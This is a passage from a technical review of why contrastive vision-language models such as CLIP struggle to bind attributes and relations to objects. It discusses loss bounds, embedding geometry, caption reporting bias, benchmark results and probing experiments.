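With a combined rate of 0.001, the first term is about 0.0007 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). With a rate of 0.5, which in practice requires deliberately adding swaps to the training data, it is about 0.35 nats. Lo infers that getting close to the lowest possible loss does not guarantee that a model has learned binding unless the remaining gap is smaller than the bound.

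The second term is small only if unrelated captions trail by much more than the spread. In the five-caption example, $\Delta - 2R$ is zero and the term equals 1, so the bound is not useful. In a real batch, where the true caption needs a lead of about 16, the same spread of 3 gives $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. Part of this term comes from averaging the scores. The bag-of-words model in the earlier table scored both captions at 10 instead of averaging their scores, and it incurred no extra loss on the unrelated captions.

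Lo checked the constants in a simulated world of six objects and four attributes, with hand-built scorers. The extra loss of the pairing-blind scorer rose linearly as $\pi$ went from 0 to 0.5. Each swap added 0.476 nats on average, against a predicted 0.477. Even with no deliberate swaps, the pairing-blind scorer's loss was 0.186 nats higher than the original scorer's, because separation was low in that small world. The simulation therefore supports the first term of the bound but does not test the regime in which the second term is negligible.

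The proof does not depend on the architecture. A network that processed the image and the caption together would get the same small reward for binding if trained only on this loss, so the result cannot explain why such networks might do better than dual encoders.

### From one wrong caption to a batch of 32,768

In a CLIP batch, each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions, and Lo leaves the analysis of the loss with many wrong captions as an open problem. For that loss, the relevant event is a swap appearing anywhere in the batch, which is much more likely than a swap in a single draw.

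An invented figure, not taken from Lo, illustrates the difference. Suppose a random web caption has a one-in-a-million chance of being a swap of the true one. The chance that an image's batch contains at least one swap of its caption is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{32767}$, or about 3%. A pairing-blind model has a loss of up to log 2 on each such image, which averages up to about 0.022 nats over all images. With only one wrong caption per image, the average would be 0.0000007 nats, more than 30,000 times lower. In one pass through CLIP's 400 million training pairs, about 13 million images would share a batch with a swap of their caption.

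A reward of 0.022 nats is small compared with 10.4, the starting loss of a model that guesses at random, but it could be large enough to affect training. The assumed rate is probably too high, since it implies that about 400 captions in the dataset are swaps of any given caption. At a rate of one in a billion, the reward would be only 0.00002 nats. Lo describes both rates as vanishing at web scale but does not measure them, so the size of the reward in real training depends on what the captions contain.

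### The lowest possible loss still requires binding

The critics' argument would be stronger if bag-of-words behaviour minimised the contrastive loss. It does not. Lo points to a known result about the best score that an unrestricted scorer can assign:

$$S^*(I, c) = \log \frac{p(c \mid I)}{q(c)} + h(I)$$

In this formula, $p(c \mid I)$ is the probability that caption $c$ accompanies image $I$, $q(c)$ is how often $c$ appears as a wrong caption, and $h(I)$ is any number that depends only on the image. People almost never caption a photograph of a red car and a blue dog "a blue car and a red dog", so the formula gives the swapped caption a much lower score than the true one. A scorer with unlimited capacity that reached the minimum of the loss would therefore bind attributes to objects correctly, but correct binding lowers the loss only slightly.

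When solutions have nearly equal loss, other factors determine which one training finds. A real network has limited capacity, and its training stops before the minimum. If it can lower the loss more by learning to recognise another breed of dog than by learning which colour belongs to which object, the small reward for binding may have no visible effect. Lo leaves open the question of which of the nearly equal solutions training finds.

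One of those solutions is a scorer that reverses binding exactly, treating each caption as if its colours were swapped. Lo proves that its extra loss is $\pi$ times the average binding margin, within an error of $\pi_{\text{impl}} R + 2e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$. The proof uses the fact that the loss is exactly $m$ higher at a lead of $-m$ than at a lead of $m$. With a swap rate of 0.001 and a margin of 3, preferring the wrong caption every time adds only 0.003 nats to the loss, so a small bias from elsewhere could push a model below chance. Flava prefers the swapped caption in three out of four of ARO's relation tests, which fits this possibility, although it also trained on other objectives that the theorem does not cover.

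Lo reports that, in a companion study on COCO photographs, raising $\pi$ from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on swaps from 62% to 70% while retrieval scores stayed flat. The theorem predicts an increase. But accuracy was already above chance with no deliberate swaps in training, and the models still got 30% of swaps wrong when every training example came with one, so something besides the missing incentive limited them in that experiment.

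*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) models an image and its caption as two products of the same hidden content, with the caption generated token by token. In this model, encoders that minimise the contrastive loss over unlimited data recover the hidden content. However, the paper also proves that a "pseudo-optimal" text encoder can reach the same minimum but be unable to tell certain captions from their altered versions.

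In their example, "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" mean the same thing, so an encoder may reasonably give both the same vector. The theorem's pseudo-optimal encoder also gives that vector to any sentence built by choosing, at each position, the word from either one. Taking "white" and "black" from the first sentence and "dog" and "cat" from the second produces "a white dog and a black cat play", which swaps the animals' colors. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for captions with a replaced or an added word.

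They show that such encoders exist but acknowledge that this does not prove training selects them. Their exact tie also seems hard to reconcile with Lo's point that the minimum loss requires binding. If the swapped sentence were sometimes the true caption of other photographs, an encoder that merged it with the original would discard part of the hidden content, and its loss would rise. The tie is therefore plausible when the data contain no swaps, and Lo's bound limits the penalty for merging when they do.

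As evidence that real encoders resemble the pseudo-optimal ones, Chen and colleagues measured how well a classifier can separate the text vectors of SugarCrepe's true captions from those of the altered ones. They used the A-distance, which runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. For swaps, it was 1.06 without hard negatives in training and 1.91 with them. By the usual formula, a distance of 1.06 corresponds to about 76% accuracy, so the vectors from the encoder trained without hard negatives already differed considerably between true and swapped captions. The classifier may also have picked up differences in style between SugarCrepe's true and false captions.

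Chen and colleagues also altered captions twice in a row to make harder negatives. Adding these to two existing training methods raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points, though accuracy on some types of edit fell slightly.

### Whether a single vector can hold the pairing

Both analyses so far allow for a dual encoder that binds attributes to objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no training can produce one that also represents basic image content, if the encoders output vectors of length one and compare them by cosine. It makes the same argument for spatial relations and for negation.

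Kang and colleagues list conditions that an ideal set of vectors would meet. A picture should score higher with the objects it shows than with other objects, and a change of colour should move a picture's vector less than a change of object. Binding requires that a picture of a red car and a blue dog and a picture of a blue car and a red dog do not have identical vectors. The contradiction then takes two steps:

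1. They place the vector for a picture of two objects where it is as close as possible to the vectors of those objects and as far as possible from all the others. The solution is the sum of the two single-object vectors, rescaled to length one.
2. They write the vector for a red car as the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a multiple $p$ of the text vector for "red". For objects that are equally associated with red, $p$ is the same.

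The picture of the red car and the blue dog then has the vector

$$\alpha(\mathbf{car} + \mathbf{dog}) + p\,\mathbf{red} + q\,\mathbf{blue}$$

up to rescaling, where $\alpha$ is the shortening factor and $q$ is the multiple for blue. The picture with the colours exchanged has the same sum, so the two are indistinguishable.

The conclusion follows from the two placement rules, but the conditions do not force those rules, because they require only that some scores exceed others. Many arrangements besides the "as close as possible" one satisfy that. For example, one could take the vectors that Kang and colleagues derive and shift each scene's vector very slightly in a different direction. For a finite set of scenes, a small enough shift preserves every strict inequality and makes the two vectors different, which is all the binding condition requires. Kang and colleagues tested random noise in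 the vectors and found that the similarity between the two pictures stayed approximately 1. A similarity just below 1 still meets their condition, although a margin that small would be useless in practice.

Lo goes further and shows that a useful version of the requirements has a solution. In this version, each photograph's own caption must score higher than every other scene's caption by some fixed margin, and the objects present must rank above the absent ones. One solution places each photograph and its true caption at the same point on the sphere, with a different point for each scene. That pair scores 1, and every other caption scores less because two different unit vectors have a cosine below 1. The objects can also be ranked correctly as long as no scene has more objects than half the number of dimensions, which is 256 objects for a vector with 512 dimensions.

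This solution is a lookup table that no network is likely to learn, so it shows only that binding is geometrically possible. It also omits Kang and colleagues' condition that recolouring an object should move the vector less than replacing the object does. Lo suspects that this condition may conflict with the ranking of objects for some vocabulary sizes but leaves the question open. Still, because binding is geometrically possible, any proof that dual encoders cannot bind must add an assumption about how they build their vectors.

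For Kang and colleagues, that assumption is addition. If an encoder adds one vector for "red" regardless of which object is red, the pairing disappears from the sum. Lo proves the text version of this in three lines: a text encoder that depends only on which words a caption contains gives the swap the same vector, so the binding margin is exactly zero. Multiplying the vectors avoids the problem. Suppose each colour and each object has a vector of random +1s and −1s, and the encoder multiplies them coordinate by coordinate ($\odot$) before adding:

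$$\mathbf{car} \odot \mathbf{red} + \mathbf{dog} \odot \mathbf{blue} \neq \mathbf{car} \odot \mathbf{blue} + \mathbf{dog} \odot \mathbf{red}$$

Lo proves that the swap margin of such a code is close to $2/k$ for a scene with $k$ objects. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the margin was 0.9995 for two objects and 0.2493 for eight. A single vector can therefore encode the pairing, though the margin shrinks as the number of objects grows.

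Kang and colleagues' assumption about how CLIP adds must be tested empirically. They found that the more labelled objects a COCO photograph contains, the lower its average similarity to each label. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity is no higher than that between a label and an image of random noise. Addition would produce this decline, but so would multiplying within each pair and then adding the results. Lo's measurements show that CLIP's text encoder separates swapped captions by an average distance of 0.237. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* also reports that a linear classifier can recover the pairing from CLIP's image and text vectors. Both findings conflict with a strict reading of the claim that swapped scenes get the same vector.

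Kang and colleagues conclude that any repair must stop representing each image and each text as a single unit vector. Their own repair keeps CLIP's weights frozen and computes a grid of cosines, with a row for each word of the caption and a column for each patch of the image. It replaces the rows for words such as "above" with fixed random ones, and a small convolutional network turns the grid into a score. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind, which tests attribute binding, and from 30.5% to 63.7% on WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations. Chance is 25% on both.

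In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the synthetic training images from one version of the repair, and it scored 25.5% on WhatsUp. A learned scoring network that received only the single image and text vectors scored 25.4%. They take these failures as confirmation that retraining cannot work, but the training sets had only about 20,000 examples, and both tests in this comparison concern spatial relations. Their main results also include a counterexample, NegCLIP, which is a version of CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions. It still uses single unit vectors, but it scored 72.4% on ARO's attribute test, compared with 68.1% for the best version of the repair.

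### Nested descriptions

A scene with eight objects has many parts but no nesting. Descriptions can also nest, as in "the dog beside the man who is holding the red umbrella". To study this, Lo extends the multiplied code to trees, using a construction from older work on storing structured information in vectors.

Each word at the bottom of the tree has a random vector of +1s and −1s. At every level, the code multiplies each part's vector by a role vector that marks its position, adds up the parts and rescales the sum to length one. The margin $m$ is 1 minus the cosine between the vector for the whole tree and the vector after two words trade places. For a tree with $b$ branches at each node and $D$ levels,

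$$m(D) = 2b^{-D}$$

The factor of 2 comes from a swap changing two words. At each level, the changed part is one of $b$ parts in the sum, so its effect shrinks by a factor of $b$. With two branches, the margin is 0.5 at two levels, 0.25 at three and 0.06 at five.

Unrelated random vectors in $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ by chance. A margin smaller than this can't be distinguished from noise. For a CLIP model with 512 dimensions, Lo estimates that nesting with two branches is readable to a depth of at most 4.5 levels, or 2 under the stricter noise threshold of $10/\sqrt{N}$ used in the simulations. Each further level requires four times as many dimensions. If the role vectors are the same at every level, some swaps deep in the tree can't be detected, however many dimensions there are, because multiplying by the same +1s and −1s twice cancels out. Using new role vectors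 at each level fixes this.

The law is exact only with infinitely many dimensions, where the vectors have no chance overlap. For finitely many dimensions, Lo's proof that the law holds up to a small percentage error has one gap. It needs the coordinates of every intermediate vector to stay evenly sized with high probability, but Lo shows only that they do so on average. In simulations with 65,536 dimensions, $m \cdot b^D$ stayed within 0.014 of the predicted 2, except where reused role vectors hid the swap.

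The law's narrow scope is a more serious limitation than the missing step. The law covers only this recursive construction, and an encoder that assigned vectors freely could store any finite set of nested captions. Lo leaves testing how margins shrink with nesting in real text encoders to future work, so the law does not show that CLIP has such a ceiling.

### Paraphrases and swaps

For search, captions with the same meaning should have similar vectors. "A blue dog and a red car" should be close to "a red car and a blue dog" but far from "a blue car and a red dog", even though all three use the same words. Lo's smoothness bound measures how strongly these two requirements conflict.

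The bound starts from an anchor, the vector of a sentence that lists the words without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Suppose the true caption and the swap both have a cosine of at least $1 - \delta$ with the anchor. Each is then within a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it, so they are at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. The image vector has length one, so the binding margin cannot exceed the distance between the captions:

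$$M \le \|\mathbf{t}_{\text{true}} - \mathbf{t}_{\text{swap}}\| \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

This holds for any image encoder, number of dimensions or training method, and some arrangements of vectors reach the limit. If $\delta$ is zero, the two caption vectors coincide and the margin cannot be positive, which is the collapse that Kang and colleagues describe.

Lo measured the distance and the ceiling on the text encoders of 18 models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN and five models fine-tuned for composition, using the same 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For each encoder, the average distance between a caption and its swap was 25% to 35% of the ceiling. One standard CLIP model had a distance of 0.237 and a ceiling of 0.936. NegCLIP came closest to its ceiling, at 34.9%, with a distance of 0.320. It differs from the other fine-tuned models in its training data, its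 negatives and the number of weights adjusted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the swapped captions.

Lo concludes that the need to keep paraphrases close does not limit current models. This conclusion depends on the choice of anchor. If the anchor were the point halfway between the two captions, geometry alone would put every encoder almost exactly at its ceiling, so Lo insists on an anchor built without reference to the pairing. The 25 to 35% figure comes from distances measured against one template sentence, and Lo has not yet repeated the measurement with another. It also covers only two-object scenes with colours.

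Lo then checked whether the distance between captions predicts errors on SugarCrepe, using 14 of the models and 4,757 test items.

| How the wrong caption differs | Average distance from the true caption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| objects swapped | 0.266 | 64.9% |
| attributes swapped | 0.305 | 68.4% |
| relation replaced | 0.339 | 70.1% |
| attribute replaced | 0.410 | 82.8% |
| object replaced | 0.490 | 92.9% |

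The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but it is computed from only five averages. Accuracy on individual items follows the same pattern, rising steadily from 58% for the tenth of items with the closest captions to 93% for the tenth with the most distant. The bound explains why close captions are hard, because a small distance leaves little room for a margin, but it is not the only explanation. Replacing an object changes a word, which moves the text vector further, but a model that only matched contents would show much the same ordering.

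The distance is much worse at predicting which models bind well. Across the 14 models, its average on SugarCrepe had a correlation of 0.07 with overall accuracy and −0.15 with accuracy on swaps. The share of the ceiling that a model used correlated more strongly with both, at 0.45 and 0.59. The two fine-tuned DAC models scored 85% and 87% overall, against 77.5% for the original CLIP, although their text encoders separated swaps little or no better. Their gains must have come largely from better alignment between the image vectors and differences that the text vectors already contained.

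Lo also uses the small distances to argue that the within-class spread $R$ is small in deployed models, which would make the second term of the loss bound negligible. But the loss uses scaled scores, and CLIP can multiply its cosines by up to 100, so a distance of 0.237 allows a spread of up to about 24, which is large enough to make that term useless. The actual spread may be far smaller, since an image vector rarely points exactly along the difference between two captions. Measuring it requires scoring photographs with both captions, not just testing the text encoder.

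## Studies of what training captions contain

How much the contrastive loss rewards binding depends on how often a caption competes with another that uses the same words differently. Lo did not measure how often this happens in web data. Researchers have studied it indirectly, either by scrambling captions and checking how much worse a model becomes at matching them to photographs, or by counting how often captions mention relations.

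### Retrieval with scrambled captions and photographs

When a model searches a set of captions for one that matches a photograph, Recall@1 is the share of photographs for which it ranks a correct caption first, and Recall@5 is the share for which it ranks one in the top five. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured both on the COCO test set in their experiment with scrambled captions and cut-up photographs. Random guessing on that set would give a Recall@1 of about 0.02%.

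| Change to the test set | CLIP, Recall@1 | CLIP, Recall@5 | BLIP, Recall@1 | BLIP, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.3% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 95.3% |
| nouns and adjectives trade places | 42.0% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 90.7% |
| all words in random order | 34.1% | 60.8% | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| photograph cut into nine shuffled tiles | 28.4% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 81.7% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP's Recall@5 on scrambled captions. But CLIP lost about a third of its correct first choices when the words were in random order and more than two-fifths when the photographs were in pieces. On the 1,000 photographs of Flickr30k, random word order reduced CLIP's Recall@1 from 78.4% to 58.7% and BLIP's from 97.2% to 90.2%. BLIP had an advantage because the versions in this test had already been fine-tuned on captions from the same collection.

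The drop reflects how much each model relied on word order, but it may also reflect unfamiliar input, since CLIP saw few scrambled sentences in training. The remaining performance is therefore a minimum for what a model can do without order, and a model trained on scrambled captions might do better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tejankar and colleagues, who replaced captions with unordered words during contrastive training and found that this did little harm to image classification.

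Every wrong caption in these test sets describes some other photograph. CLIP could still find the right caption for a third of the COCO photographs when the captions' words were shuffled, because few other photographs in the set had similar contents. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the large training sets also contain few similar photographs, since their makers wanted to cover many concepts and had no reason to collect pictures whose captions use nearly the same words.

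### What people leave out of a caption

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images. After removing phrases like "under $25", they found common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" in only 0.2% of the captions. They also noted that a contrastive batch may include several dog breeds, which a model must tell apart, but hardly ever includes two images whose descriptions differ only in a preposition.

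*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same group, attributes the shortage to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out information that readers do not need. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The second caption would give a model practice in counting and position, but it contains details that the person's friends do not need. The same habit explains why captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture or what will happen next.

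To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched several training sets for keywords that signal four skills. The spatial keywords were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", the temporal ones were "before" and "after", the counting ones were the numbers from two to ten, and the negation ones were "not" and "n't". They then read 100 matches for each skill in each set to estimate how many described something visible in the image. In LAION-2B, 0.3% of captions contained a spatial keyword, but only about a third of those were estimated to describe a visible spatial relation. The table gives the estimates after checking.

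| Training text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Molmo is an open multimodal language model trained partly on detailed human captions. GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 data. Many keyword matches in that data failed the check because the description was wrong, for example "left of" when the object was on the right.

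These are rough lower estimates. The spatial list has only four phrases and omits "behind" and "next to". It also omits "on", because a small sample contained phrases like "on sale" but almost no spatial uses of the word. A wider list would raise the percentages, though probably not enough to change the conclusion for LAION-2B. The percentage is small, but 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million.

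The counts also leave out the kind of binding that most tests measure. Kamath and colleagues deliberately exclude colours. "Black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, and the colour looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". This frequency and consistent appearance help to explain why CLIP recognises colours, but not why dual encoders fail to match two colours to two objects. A keyword search cannot count the captions that would teach them to do so.

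Other corpus studies count how often words or objects appear in captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how much more often two words share a caption in LAION-400M than their separate frequencies would predict, and relates this to the accuracy of CLIP and of multimodal language models. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) uses the frequency of single objects to predict how well CLIP retrieves pictures of combinations that are missing from its training captions. The first study's word-pair counts do not distinguish "a red car" from "a car beside a red barn", and the second study covers only tangible objects. Both studies therefore concern which things a model can recognise together rather than how those things are related.

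### Short captions and opening sentences

Web captions are short and leave little room to describe relations between objects. Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, worked with a billion web images whose original captions had a median length of seven words, the length of "a red car and a blue dog".

Training on such captions affects how models handle longer ones. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* using DOCCI, a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions that usually open with a one-sentence summary. They kept the first two sentences, which fit easily within CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. Although the copies added no information, retrieval became worse for all four models, and much worse for SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Swapping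 the two original sentences also lowered every model's score, by 8.5 points for SigLIP 2.

Fine-tuning on longer captions did not remove the problem. Lavoie and colleagues tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to paragraph-length text. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of the DOCCI captions lowered its score by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. Deletion also removes information, so the swap is the better measure of sensitivity to position. In their explanation, the model can reduce the loss without learning to use the rest of the caption, because the opening summary is usually enough to match a caption to its image. When they retrained without the summary sentence, the drop from swapping fell to 3.5 points.

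CLIP makes some use of the later sentences in a caption. Removing the second sentence lowered the caption retrieval score of OpenAI's CLIP by 21.5 points on Urban1k, a set of street scenes, and by 9.5 points on DOCCI. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that street scenes have similar summaries, so the second sentence is needed to tell them apart. Swapping the two sentences on Urban1k made almost no difference.

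This suggests that models use whatever distinguishes one caption from another, which is rarely a relation. Kamath and colleagues observe that when captions include spatial or counting words, those words tend to follow the most salient information, which is already enough to find the image in the batch.

### Scores on the skills that captions leave out

A skill that is rare in the training text might still be learned, so Kamath and colleagues tested it directly. Each of their four tests asks for the correct caption or answer:

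- The spatial test uses photographs from What'sUp, the benchmark from their 2023 study, in which the same objects appear in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of or right of a table.
- The counting test asks how many objects are in a picture, from two to ten.
- The negation test asks which attribute an object does not have, with captions such as "a photo of a chair that is not wooden".
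- The temporal test asks whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

| Test | Chance | Six OpenCLIP models | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 25.0% | 26.0–30.6% | 61.7% | 87.6% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 23.3–64.1% | 48.9% | 83.8% |
| Negation | 25.0% | 11.5–15.5% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Temporal | 50.0% | 51.5–59.0% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and these versions were trained mainly on LAION. Human experts scored 100% on all four tests. The ten models with public training data scored 54 points lower on average, with a gap of about 64 points for the six dual encoders and 40 for the four multimodal language models.

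OpenCLIP's negation scores are about half of chance level. Kamath and colleagues traced this to the models ignoring the word "not". Three of the four captions for each image deny an attribute that the object has, so a model that ignores "not" scores those three as good matches and the only true caption as a poor one.

Kamath and colleagues argue that models score higher on skills that appear more often in their training data. This broadly fits OpenCLIP, which does best relative to chance on counting, the most common of the four skills in LAION. However, some of the counting pictures came from LAION, so the models may have seen them. The pattern does not hold between the two multimodal language models. The share of spatial language in Molmo's data is less than half that in LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo scores 26 points higher on the spatial test. One likely reason is that Molmo also trained on object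 coordinates, which a keyword search does not find. Supervision other than captions can therefore improve spatial scores.

A small experiment in the 2023 study is cleaner because it holds the model and the pictures fixed. "Behind" is rare in LAION, but "background" occurs in 0.84% of captions. Two OpenCLIP models correctly identified which object was behind the other 52% of the time, about chance. When Kamath and colleagues changed the captions to say "in the background", accuracy rose to 67%. The models had some of the spatial information and could use it better with a more familiar word. Kamath and colleagues found no other common word that would allow the same test.

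In 2026, Kamath and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They evaluated 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes and training lengths, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs, and fitted a curve of error against compute. As compute grows, error falls steeply on ImageNet but does not fall on the spatial and temporal tests. On negation it stays near 87%, and on counting it falls so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. They acknowledge that such curves can break at larger scales. Adding web captions translated from other languages did not help overall either, although that comparison rests on one model.

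The flat curves show that more of the same training does not help, but they cannot show which part of the training causes the problem, because all 32 models used the same loss and captions from the same source.

### Better instructions for annotators

If reporting bias is a habit, people should drop it when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under the instructions used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (Molmo's caption set), and under a new set that asked for all four skills. The table shows how many of the 100 captions written under each set of instructions used each skill.

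| Skill used in the caption | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Negation and temporal language became common only when annotators were asked for them, though the new instructions produced fewer spatial descriptions than PixMo's. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, the shares of captions with spatial language and with counting roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions used negation or temporal language.

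The group lacked the resources to collect enough of these captions to train a model, so they simulated the effect for counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, adding questions from an existing counting dataset until 39% of the examples involved counting, the share their instructions had produced. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A control model, fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples with 6.9% counting, reached 50.7%. The extra counting examples therefore added 3.7 points, a real but small gain next to the human score of 100%. The experiment used questions and answers rather than the new captions, and it does not show how a contrastive model would respond.

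### Whether another loss could learn more from the same captions

Reporting bias in captions, rather than the contrastive objective, may explain why vision-language models reason poorly about spatial relations. If captions never describe where things are, no loss computed from them can reward a model for learning it. This argument does not strictly apply to LAION-2B, which has about two million captions with usable spatial language, so what matters in practice is how much a model learns from them under each loss.

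Captioning and contrastive losses differ greatly in how much they penalize a model for missing a rarely mentioned relation. Suppose, for illustration, that one caption in a thousand says whether one object is above or under another. A model that writes captions word by word and cannot see the difference loses up to log 2 on that word, or 0.0007 per caption on average. A contrastive model loses almost nothing unless its batch also contains a caption that is identical except for the preposition. If one such caption in a hundred had a match like this, the average penalty would be 0.000007. Counting how often captions mention a relation therefore cannot show by itself whether the data or the loss is responsible for a model's failure to learn it.

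In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained contrastive models and captioning models from scratch on the same billion web images and captions, with closely matched size and compute. They then froze the image encoders and trained the same small decoder on top of each to answer questions. On GQA, whose questions often concern attributes and relations, the captioning loss got slightly more out of the same captions. The larger captioning encoder scored 58.3% and the contrastive one 55.3%, while the difference between the smaller models was only 0.9 points.

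The advantage appears far larger on caption tests, but much of it may be misleading. Stone and colleagues report that a captioning model from this study scored 82% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects and 88% on its swapped attributes, compared with 60% and 62% for CLIP. The caption-only model that Udandarao and colleagues trained would close more than half of that gap, so much of the lead could come from knowing which captions sound natural. On ARO, Tschannen and colleagues found that a captioning decoder with no access to the image scored nearly as high as the full model.

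In a 2023 study, Kamath and colleagues kept CLIP's contrastive loss and fine-tuned the model on four million LAION captions that all contained spatial prepositions. Its score on What'sUp rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%, where chance is 25%, so the low share of spatial captions in LAION cannot fully explain the poor performance. The captions may still have been poor training data, since writers do not agree on whether "left" means the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture. Fine-tuning on cleaner captions generated from object annotations raised scores on test pictures from the same sources by about 15 points, but lowered the What'sUp score to 26.7%.

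They then gave each of the four million captions a hard negative with the opposite preposition, so that the loss would reward CLIP for getting the relation right. The training loss stayed near 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the altered captions. CLIP could narrow the choice to the true caption and its altered version but could not learn which was correct, and larger CLIP models did no better. Because the experiment addressed both rare words and a weak incentive, the failure points to the architecture, the noisy captions or the short training as a further cause.

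Part of the difficulty may lie in the text encoder. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares how much information a simple classifier can recover from CLIP's caption vector and from the list of words in the caption. On human-written descriptions of image regions, the vector kept 97% of the signal about colour but only 31% about spatial relations. The spatial words were in these captions, so the encoder lost information that was in its input. A shortage of such words in the training captions may explain why it never learned to preserve that information.

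The strongest evidence for the data explanation comes from large-scale rewriting of captions. Stone and colleagues kept the contrastive loss, had Gemini 1.5 Flash write new descriptions with a median length of 57 words, and reported large gains on ARO and SugarCrepe. But they also replaced the text encoder with a pretrained language model and added synthetic hard negatives, which change the examples that the loss compares.

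## Experiments on what the image and text encoders already represent

A caption test cannot show whether a dual encoder's vectors lack information about which colour belongs to which object, or whether they contain it but cosine similarity does not use it. Researchers distinguish these cases by freezing the encoders and changing only the readout, the rule that turns vectors into an answer. If a new readout succeeds where cosine similarity failed, the vectors probably already contained the information, unless the readout learned the answers during its own training.

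### Probing each vector for an object's colour

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, tests CLIP on three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals, but the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a model can use position as a shortcut to the answer. PUG:SPARE removes this shortcut. CLIP chose the true caption over one with the attributes swapped 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

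Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a frozen vector as input. For each object, such as the cube, one probe predicts its colour from the image vector alone and another from the caption vector alone. They tested the probes on pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in training. The image probes scored 96%, 99% and 95% on the three sets, and the caption probes scored 100%, 99% and 100%.

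Random guessing among eight colours would score 12%, but a probe on a bag-of-words vector would score 56% on CLEVR. The vector would show which colours are in the scene but not which object has which, so the probe would always be right when both objects had the same colour, which happens one time in eight, and right half the time otherwise. Probes on CLIP's vectors score far above both levels, so the vectors do encode which colour belongs to which object.

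It is less clear whether CLIP's training produced this pairing of colours with objects. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from random weights to report which colours a scene contains, without rewarding them for attaching the colours to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions on CLEVR. Koishigarina and colleagues take the drop from CLIP's scores as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding. But 85% is far above 56%, so the caption encoder kept much of the pairing even though its training did not reward it.

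Probes also partly succeed on encoders with no training. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses a stricter test in which a probe must rank both objects in a scene above every absent one. The probe succeeded on 60% of captions and 71% of images when the encoders had random weights, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP. A random network still gives different scenes different vectors, and a trained classifier can often find a direction that separates them. The probe results are therefore evidence that CLIP's vectors contain the pairing, but they are weaker evidence that CLIP learned to represent it, and they do not test whether CLIP uses it.

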